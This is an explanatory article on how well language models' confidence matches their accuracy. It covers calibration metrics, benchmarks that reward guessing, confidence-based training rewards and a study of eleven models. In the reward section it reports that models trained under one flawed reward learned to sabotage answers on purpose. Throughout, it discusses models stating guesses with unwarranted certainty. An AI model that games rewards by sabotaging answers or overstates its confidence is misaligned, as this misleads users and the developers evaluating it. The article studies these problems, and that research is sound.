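# Overconfidence in AI Systems When the Evidence Is Thin

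## What calibration means and how it is measured

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often state a guess in the same tone as a well-supported fact. For example, a chatbot might say that Monte Albán, an ancient city in Mexico's Valley of Oaxaca, had professional soldiers between 300 and 100 BCE, and that it had them between 500 and 900 CE. Seshat, a databank of scholarly knowledge about past societies, labels the first claim "Confident" and the second "Inferred", meaning that it rests on indirect evidence because direct evidence is sparse or missing. If the chatbot stated both in the same tone, a reader could not tell which claim was inferred.

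Researchers study this problem under the name of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A system is well calibrated if 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence are true, 60% of those to which it gives 60%, and so on. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

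where $\hat{Y}$ is the system's answer, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the system's confidence. If confidence runs higher than accuracy on average, the system is overconfident. Users then have no good way to decide which answers to check: they may trust faulty answers or doubt accurate ones, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

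Calibration is a property of groups of claims. One false claim made at 90% confidence doesn't show that a system is miscalibrated, since one in ten such claims should be false. Calibration also differs from accuracy. A system that is right three times in ten and reports 30% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. Guo and colleagues found the opposite combination when they compared two image classifiers, a five-layer network of a 1998 design and a 110-layer network of a 2016 design. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They tentatively suggest that a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by raising its confidence.

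### Where to read a model's confidence

An image classifier outputs a probability with every label, but a chatbot usually answers without one. Researchers therefore derive a probability from the model's internal probabilities, ask the model to state one, or infer one from the wording of the answer.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is about 0.71.

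A token probability measures how likely one string of text is to follow another, which differs from how likely a claim is to be true. "Kennedy", "John F. Kennedy" and "JFK" may all be correct, and the model's probability is split among them. The probability also depends heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took five open models and four sets of questions, held each answer and its grade fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer. After the bare question, the average token score was 0.149, and the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and its probability, the average was 0.732, and the models looked overconfident in all 20. If a model reasons in writing before it answers and has already written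 "therefore the answer should be C", the token probability of the final C largely reflects that sentence, as Michael and colleagues noticed in their own data.

Stated confidence avoids some of this. The researcher asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes a probability such as 80%. This works even when a company does not release token probabilities. But the figure is itself generated text, and *ConfTuner* (2025) notes that developers do not explicitly train language models to put their confidence into words. The figure is therefore not guaranteed to reflect how likely the answer is to be correct. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for models to rate, the models rated the reference answer only 0.056 higher, on average, than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. In 22% of the pairs, they rated the wrong answer higher. When two correct forms of the same answer were spelled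 differently, their ratings differed by 0.152 on average.

Most readers judge a model's confidence by its wording. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists hedging words such as "possibly", assurances ("I'm sure") and mentions of a source ("Wikipedia says") among the linguistic markers of certainty. Researchers must convert these phrases into numbers before they can compute anything from them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to do this: people assign a value to each expression, researchers learn the values from a small set of graded answers, or another language model judges the expression in context. With any of these methods, the phrase may reflect a learned manner of speaking more than the model's chance of being right. Michael and colleagues had not planned a conversion,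 so they dropped from their analysis the 54 answers in which models replied "maybe" or "I'm not sure". That decision was defensible, but it removed exactly the answers in which a model had expressed doubt in ordinary language.

All three signals depend on how developers trained the model. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, so its token probabilities roughly reflect which continuations are common in the training text. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In this stage, developers train the model on example answers, on human preferences (people compare answers, and training makes the preferred sort more likely) or on automatic rewards, such as those from a program that checks calculations. These procedures do not in themselves require that claims made at 80% confidence be true 80% of the time. If people prefer assured answers, preference training might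 even worsen calibration. Michael and colleagues raise that possibility, but their experiment does not test it.

### From a diagram to a single number

Researchers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram, which *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces to a 1977 work by Murphy and Winkler. After marking each answer right or wrong, they sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If the system is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that confidence exceeds accuracy in that bin. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues warn, so a large gap may reflect only a handful of answers.

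Three numbers summarise what the diagram leaves to the eye. Write $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. There are $n$ answers in $M$ bins, and bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of them, with accuracy $\text{acc}(B_m)$ and average confidence $\text{conf}(B_m)$. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by their size:

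$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Because of the absolute value, ECE does not reveal the direction of the error. For that, researchers subtract accuracy from average confidence over all the answers, and a positive difference is overconfidence:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

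The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

For example, a system might give 100 answers and get 35 of 50 right at 0.9 confidence, 18 of 30 right at 0.7, and 11 of 20 right at 0.5.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE | Sum of squared errors |
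|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.10 | 12.5 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.03 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| All | 100 | 64 | 0.64 | +0.12 | 0.14 | 25.0 |

The ECE is 0.14. Average confidence is 0.76 and accuracy is 0.64, so overconfidence is 0.12. The ECE is larger than the overconfidence because the answers at 0.5 are slightly underconfident, which adds 0.01 to the ECE and subtracts 0.01 from the overconfidence. The squared errors on the 100 answers sum to 25, so the Brier score is 0.25. A system that gave 0.5 confidence every time would get the same score, since each answer would have a squared error of 0.25 whether right or wrong. The 15 wrong answers at 0.9 add 0.81 each, or 12.15 in all, which is nearly half the total.

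Some gaps in the table are more reliable evidence of miscalibration than others. At 0.5, perfect calibration would mean 10 right answers out of 20, and the system got 11, a difference that chance often produces. At 0.9, it would mean 45 right out of 50, but the system got 35, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. ECE includes both gaps without separating chance from real miscalibration. Since it counts every deviation as positive, even a perfectly calibrated system will usually show some error in a small sample. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), another survey, uses the name "estimated calibration error" instead because the figure comes from a sample. The result also depends on where the researcher sets the bin boundaries. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) used ten bins, while Michael and colleagues added an eleventh for answers with a confidence of exactly 1.

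A more serious limitation of ECE is that it can be zero even when confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the system gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.64, they fall into one bin, where the accuracy is also 0.64. The ECE and the overconfidence are then zero, and the Brier score drops to 0.2304. The system has improved on all three measures, but its confidence no longer helps a reader tell which 36 answers are wrong.

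To detect this, researchers use a measure of ranking called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Giving every answer 0.64 yields an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. The original confidences yield about 0.57, so they carried a little information. Suppose the system kept its original groups but replaced 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 with the accuracies 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55. The ECE would again be zero, the AUROC would stay at 0.57, and the Brier score would fall to 0.2265. In this example, correcting the confidence levels improves the Brier score by 0.0235, while sorting the answers into groups improves it by only 0.0039 compared with giving every answer 0.64. The Brier score reflects both effects, which is one reason to report it. It also belongs to a family of scores that reward a system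 for reporting its true chance of being right.

Uninformative confidence occurs in practice. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked only for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Subtracting a constant from those figures could bring the ECE close to zero, but it would not make them more useful for finding errors. Kim and Kang therefore recommend reporting a ranking measure alongside ECE.

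### Rare facts and unsettled questions

A model can have low accuracy at high confidence for more than one reason. Michael and colleagues argue that no language model can provide only truthful information, because some uncertainties are irreducible and because the model's information is limited. The distinction matters a great deal for claims about the past, where evidence can be thin for either reason.

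A fact may be well established but rare in a model's training text. For example, an archivist could easily find the name of a small town's 1931 mayor in the council minutes. If the training text mentions the name once or never, the model may still produce a plausible surname. The evidence is thin only for the model. It can avoid guessing by using a search tool or by abstaining, which means declining to answer.

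The surviving record may also not settle the question. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues note in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* that estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population run from 50 million to over 150 million. A search tool cannot retrieve a census that has not survived, so the best available answer is a range, or an inference that is labeled as an inference. Seshat's *Code book* (2021) gives the example of a society that moved goods overland across large rivers and built mainly in wood. It may be reasonable to infer that this society had bridges even if no source mentions any, since wooden bridges rot. But it would be a mistake to assert their existence as confidently as that of a stone bridge that still stands.

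The model's situation is arguably the same in both cases, since all it has is its training text. A low token probability for an answer is compatible with both a rare fact and an unsettled question. Human researchers face a similar difficulty. The Seshat databank therefore lets only a specialist in the field enter the value "unknown", which confirms that gaps in the record prevent any other entry. A research assistant who has searched without success may enter only "suspected unknown". Seshat has a suspected unknown, not yet checked by an expert, for soldiers at Monte Albán between 200 and 500 CE, the period between the two claims above. The record may contain no evidence about them, or the search may have missed the right excavation report.

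The two also overlap. Hauser and colleagues point out that historians have studied the Global North more widely than the Global South, and that recent periods have left more documents than ancient ones. For many societies, little evidence survives, and little of that has been published. But a model should treat the two cases differently. It can reasonably state a rare fact with full assurance if it is correct, but stating one answer to an unsettled question that way misleads the reader even if the answer happens to be true, because the evidence doesn't justify that assurance.

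### What can stand in for an answer key

Each of the measures above uses $y_i$, which records whether an answer is right. Researchers determine $y_i$ from an answer key, the set of accepted correct answers. Without a key, there is no accuracy to compare with confidence, so ECE, overconfidence, the Brier score and AUROC are undefined.

Even for settled facts, researchers must choose how closely an answer has to match the answer key. Kim and Kang first accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it, and then required an exact match. Under the stricter rule, average accuracy fell by 0.106 across the 15 combinations they compared. The models' stated confidence did not change, so their measured overconfidence rose by the same amount.

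Known frequencies can sometimes replace an answer key. Michael and colleagues asked models to predict the age at death of a person of a given sex who had already reached a given age, and to state the chance that the prediction would be within a certain number of years of the truth. They then compared that chance with United States life tables. This method doesn't require knowing when any particular person died, but it does require a large number of similar cases that someone has counted, which a single case like the Roman Empire can't provide. For unsettled questions about the past, the available substitutes for an answer key are weaker.

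One way to check a model's claims about the past is to wait for later discoveries. A new inscription or excavation can settle a guess independently of what anyone thought when it was made. But discoveries are few and far from a random sample. Archaeologists dig where they expect to find something, and stone outlasts wood, so a model's record on the claims that later finds test may differ a lot from its record on the rest. Finding nothing is also inconclusive, since the evidence may have perished or may lie just outside the area searched. And the model must have made its claim without access to reports of the find, which is hard to guarantee when its training text includes much of the internet.

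Another substitute is expert grading of the evidence. Specialists judge how well the evidence supports each claim, and researchers check whether the model's answers match those grades. This is close to the right test, because it measures whether a model can distinguish a documented fact from an inference, but it doesn't show whether the claims are true. A model may correctly report that the evidence points towards wooden bridges in a society that had none. A grade such as "inferred" also has no probability attached, so there is no way to tell whether a model should give it 60% or 90%. The grading is also uneven. In the history test that Hauser and colleagues built from Seshat, experts had reviewed 14,000 of the 36,000 data points, and supervised graduate-level research assistants had coded the rest. The team expects review to change less than 5% of the data, and acknowledges that new evidence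 can overturn any of it.

The last option is to measure agreement with specialists directly, by asking them the same questions and counting how often the model gives their answer. Seshat's *How we work* describes a network of over 100 historians, archaeologists, anthropologists and other specialists, so such panels are feasible. However, a model trained on the specialists' publications may only be repeating them, and then its agreement adds no independent support. If the whole field is mistaken, a model that shares the mistake will score well. Specialists also do not always agree on a single answer. For the Parthian Empire between 41 and 226 CE, Seshat lists professional soldiers as present in one entry and absent in another, marks both "Confident", and notes that scholars disagree. A model that put the chance at 50% would reflect the state of the debate, but its score would not show whether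 the Parthians had professional soldiers.

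## The birthday question and why tests reward guessing

Language models often invent an answer when asked for a person's birthday, even though the question has only one correct answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, and two also named the wrong university.

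Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and his three coauthors, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace them to two stages of a model's development. They argue that the statistics of pretraining, in which a base model learns to predict text, make some errors unavoidable. Later, developers compare models on tests that give more credit for a lucky guess than for admitting ignorance.

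### A text generator is also a classifier

A base model assigns a probability to every statement it could produce, so people can use it to sort true statements from false ones by accepting those with a high probability and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that sorts badly must also write many falsehoods, provided it is calibrated in a certain weak sense.

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ a set of plausible errors, such as birthdays with the wrong date. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors at all. Real training text has plenty, which should only make matters worse. The sorting test mixes statements drawn from the training text with randomly chosen errors, half and half, and the model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Their Corollary 1 then holds for any base model:

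$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that the model misclassifies in the sorting test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. For birthdays it is about 1/364, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
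- $\delta$ is a calibration gap: the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

The factor of two comes from the half-and-half mixture. The model generates a wrongly accepted error with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, but that error makes up only half of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the sorting test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the sorting error. Wrongly rejecting a valid statement raises the generation error less directly. If $\delta$ is zero, the model gives rejected statements the same total probability as they have in the training text. Little of this can fall on valid statements, because at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them are rejected and each gets at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest falls on errors.

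For example, suppose a base model has seen nothing about the birthdays of 1,000 people and gives all 365 dates equal probability. Each of the 365,000 possible statements then has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model rejects them all. It misclassifies the valid half of the test, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ 0.5, and $\delta$ is zero because it accepts nothing. The bound requires an error rate of at least 99.725%, and the model's actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

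This model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is appropriate when nothing is known about the birthday. But when it generates a sentence, it picks one date and states it without qualification. The uncertainty remains in the token probabilities, which the reader cannot see.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the accepted statements had too much probability in total, scaling their probabilities down by a common factor would improve the model's training score, so little gap remains once training has settled. A small $\delta$ is a weaker condition than a low ECE, because it concerns a single threshold. A base model that always produced "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large and it would predict text very poorly.

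The result implies that whatever makes it hard to sort valid statements from errors also leads models to produce errors. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows regular patterns, whereas birthdays follow none. Counting letters follows a rule, but DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues attribute this to models receiving text in tokens that may span several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

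### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues estimate a minimum error rate for facts without a pattern. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The idea goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded a long series of birds, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is roughly the share of records whose species appears only once. If many species have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up yet. Similarly, the birthdays that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how many it omits. A model is expected to make errors on the omitted birthdays, but it may well memorise those that appear once.

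Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, as the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. If ten training sentences give Einstein's birthday four times, Newton's four times and two private citizens' once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, not 2/4, because $N$ counts sentences rather than people. The error rate also weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text, so a mistake about Einstein's birthday counts more than one about a private citizen's.

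With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - s_N, \qquad s_N = \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays $K$ is 364, so $2/K$ is about 0.005. The term $s_N$ depends on the amount of data. With a million training examples it is 0.118, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees only about 8% errors, less $\delta$. With 100 million it is 0.015, and the guarantee rises to 18%. The bound is also nearly tight, since Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate.

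The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is chosen at random, independently of the others, and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that users ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training text, and that the model is a calibrated base model. Post-training may raise $\delta$ and lower the error rate. When the singleton rate is near zero, as it is for the capitals of countries, the bound is uninformative. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version published in *Nature*, add a case that the theorem doesn't explain. Books and articles usually appear many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other works' references, so their singleton rate should be low, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest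 that a neural network is simply a less reliable store of titles than a database.

The assumption of one correct answer also limits the theorem to facts that are rare in the training text, such as a birthday that appears only in one obituary. The theorem does not cover the peak population of the Roman Empire, because no single figure is valid, no matter how often one appears in print.

Whether hallucination is inevitable depends partly on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that every computable model must hallucinate. They list all models and all questions, then define the true answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one question.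 Kalai and colleagues answer arguments of this kind with a counterexample. A program with a fixed database of answers and a calculator can output "I don't know" to everything else, and so never state a falsehood. Mohsin and colleagues count any output that differs from the defined truth as a hallucination, which would include an abstention. Their proof therefore establishes that no model can answer every question correctly. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, agrees with that and concludes that models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

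### One point for a guess, none for silence

If abstention is possible, post-training could teach it. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's standard tests, called benchmarks, discourage developers from doing so. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so any guess that could be right scores better on average than abstaining. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. A model that gave Kalai's birthday as "sometime in autumn" would be correct but score 0, whereas it might score 1 by guessing "30 September".

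Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. The advantage of guessing shows in the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to the *Nature* version of the paper, o4-mini answers almost every question and gets over three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

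Guessing provably maximises this kind of score, though the idea that this has shaped actual models is more of a conjecture. Kalai and colleagues are surely right that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, algorithms and designs, but they don't measure how much hallucination this causes.

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$. Answering then earns

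$$p - (1-p)L$$

on average, which is positive only if $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold $t$, set $L/(1+L) = t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second as 2.) Suppose that a model has an 80% chance of naming a small town's 1931 mayor correctly:

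| Threshold $t$ | Penalty $L$ | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | Abstain |

Exams for people have used penalties like these. The American SAT once deducted points for wrong answers, as has India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, and doing so in the benchmarks that developers already compete on instead of adding another specialist test of hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, nobody can say whether a cautious model or a bold one behaved correctly, because each can be best under some penalty.

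Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | The same with the agreement check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | The same with the agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
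| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty, the check raised every score. Stating the penalty also helped without the check. Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without mentioning it, and 0.22 when the question stated the rule.

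However, the models adjusted far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the rule. They would have scored higher by never answering. A penalty gives a model a reason to abstain but doesn't help it identify which of its answers are wrong. If a model is about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, it can respond to the penalty only by abstaining more or less at random.

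Kalai and colleagues raise some objections themselves. Users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so good behaviour under a stated rule may not carry over to ordinary use. The right penalty also depends on how much harm an error would do, and an invented meaning for an acronym matters less than an invented weight limit for an elevator. Finally, the scheme has no category for a hedged answer. A historian would probably like a model to give a range for the Roman population, but a grader would have to mark the range as right, wrong or an abstention. Mohsin and colleagues count grading as only one of four sources of hallucination, alongside the limits of computation, flawed training data, and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy.

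Some evaluations now distinguish errors from abstentions. The *Nature* version cites a "net score" from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, setting the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark run by the company Artificial Analysis, reports a hallucination rate beside accuracy. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 achieved the benchmark's highest accuracy yet in April 2026, at 57%, but answered wrongly nearly nine times out of ten when it lacked the knowledge. Both measures are additions to the established tests, an approach Kalai and colleagues consider insufficient. In their *Nature* version, from April 2026, WildBench was still the only one of the ten benchmarks they selected that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

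### Paying for accurate confidence

Right-or-wrong grading also occurs inside training, where its effect is easier to observe. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For models that reason in writing, the usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed it. They had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted the squared error of that confidence, which is the Brier score of a single answer. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

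$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so a model earns the most, $p^2$ on average, by stating the true probability. With a 60% chance of being right, it earns an average of 0.36 if it states 60%, 0.27 if it states 90% and 0.20 if it states 100%. Under the usual reward, it would average 0.60 whatever it stated. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

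If a model were scored only by a penalty equal to the squared error between its confidence and whether it was right, it could do best by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Each would earn 0, while an answer with an honest 60% confidence would earn −0.24 on average, and the model would be perfectly calibrated despite getting everything wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that adding one point for a correct answer prevents this only if the squared error has a weight of 1 or less. At a weight of 2, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12 on average even with honest confidence, which is still less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. They report that models trained on such rewards learned to sabotage some of their answers on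 ordinary datasets. Damani and colleagues had tried rewards with this flaw but found no clear evidence of sabotage.

Tan and colleagues also connect this reward to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Imagine asking the same question under every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, with the penalty $t/(1-t)$ each time, and having the model answer only where the threshold is below its stated confidence $q$. If each threshold has weight $2(1-t)$, a right answer earns

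$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2$$

in total, and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2$$

These are exactly the two rewards above. Stating a confidence of 80% amounts to agreeing to answer at every threshold up to 80%.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

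| Training | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The middle row is what one would expect from a model that claims 100% confidence every time, because the ECE equals the error rate on both the familiar questions (0.37 and 37%) and the unfamiliar ones (0.46 and 46%). The model's confidence scores ranked its answers no better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unequal, since this model had never practised stating its confidence before the test. But asking it to analyse its uncertainty first lowered the ECE on familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34, so a better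 prompt would not have closed the gap.

With the calibration reward, the ECE on familiar questions fell almost to zero, and accuracy dropped by about one point. The ranking of answers by confidence improved less. The Brier score was 0.21, while a model with the same accuracy that stated 62% confidence every time would have scored about 0.235. Much of the gain came from lowering the model's inflated average confidence, and a smaller part from learning which answers to doubt. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on familiar problems and from 0.49 to 0.25 on unfamiliar questions.

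An average gap of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. A separate model that Damani and colleagues trained only to predict whether an answer was right did nearly as well on these questions, with an ECE of 0.24, though its AUROC was only 0.58. They acknowledge that the error outside the training domain is often high, and that their model may still assign high confidence to several contradictory answers. They trained models of only one size, so it is also unclear how well the method works on much larger ones.

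Later work changes the reward or the way a model expresses its confidence. The squared error penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, so Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalise one more than the other. In their experiments, these rewards tended to shift the models' confidence in the intended direction. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that training a model's confidence by having it put that confidence into words is inefficient, and proposes a numerical readout that training can adjust directly. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach from a single best answer to a distribution over answers, which would suit a disputed date or population better than one figure with a percentage.

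All of these methods need an answer key, as Tan and colleagues state. Even the HotPotQA questions with missing paragraphs had known answers, so they are a good stand-in for facts that are rare in the training text, but not for unsettled questions. For unsettled questions, a developer could use a databank such as Seshat as the key, but the model would then learn to estimate the chance that its answer matches the databank's entry. Where Seshat's entry that an army had professional soldiers is an inference, a model trained this way could earn nearly the full reward for stating it with 99% confidence.

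## Eleven models asked how sure they are

In a preregistered study, meaning that they committed to their analyses in advance, Michael and colleagues asked eleven language models how likely their answers were to be correct. The models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by nine percentage points. They were much too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones.

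Companies market five of the eleven as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six are chat models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All eleven date from 2024 or 2025.

The wording of a request can change the confidence a model states, so every model got the same instructions for a given set of questions. In most sets, the model had to reason briefly, answer, and give a probability from 0 to 1 that was "an honest reflection" of its chance of being right. For multiple-choice questions, it gave a probability for every option, and the researchers took the highest as its confidence. For HaluEval, the researchers instead supplied an answer, told the model that the answer was its own, and asked only for a confidence. About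 half of these answers were deliberately false, so the 52% accuracy reflects the test's design and not the models' skill.

The table gives averages over the eleven models, calculated from the results that Michael and colleagues list for each one. The differences were calculated before rounding.

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science, multiple choice) | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 |
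| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true or false trivia) | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 751 | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval (supplied answers) | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 |

These figures, weighted by the number of questions, average about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the published averages, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is again nine points.

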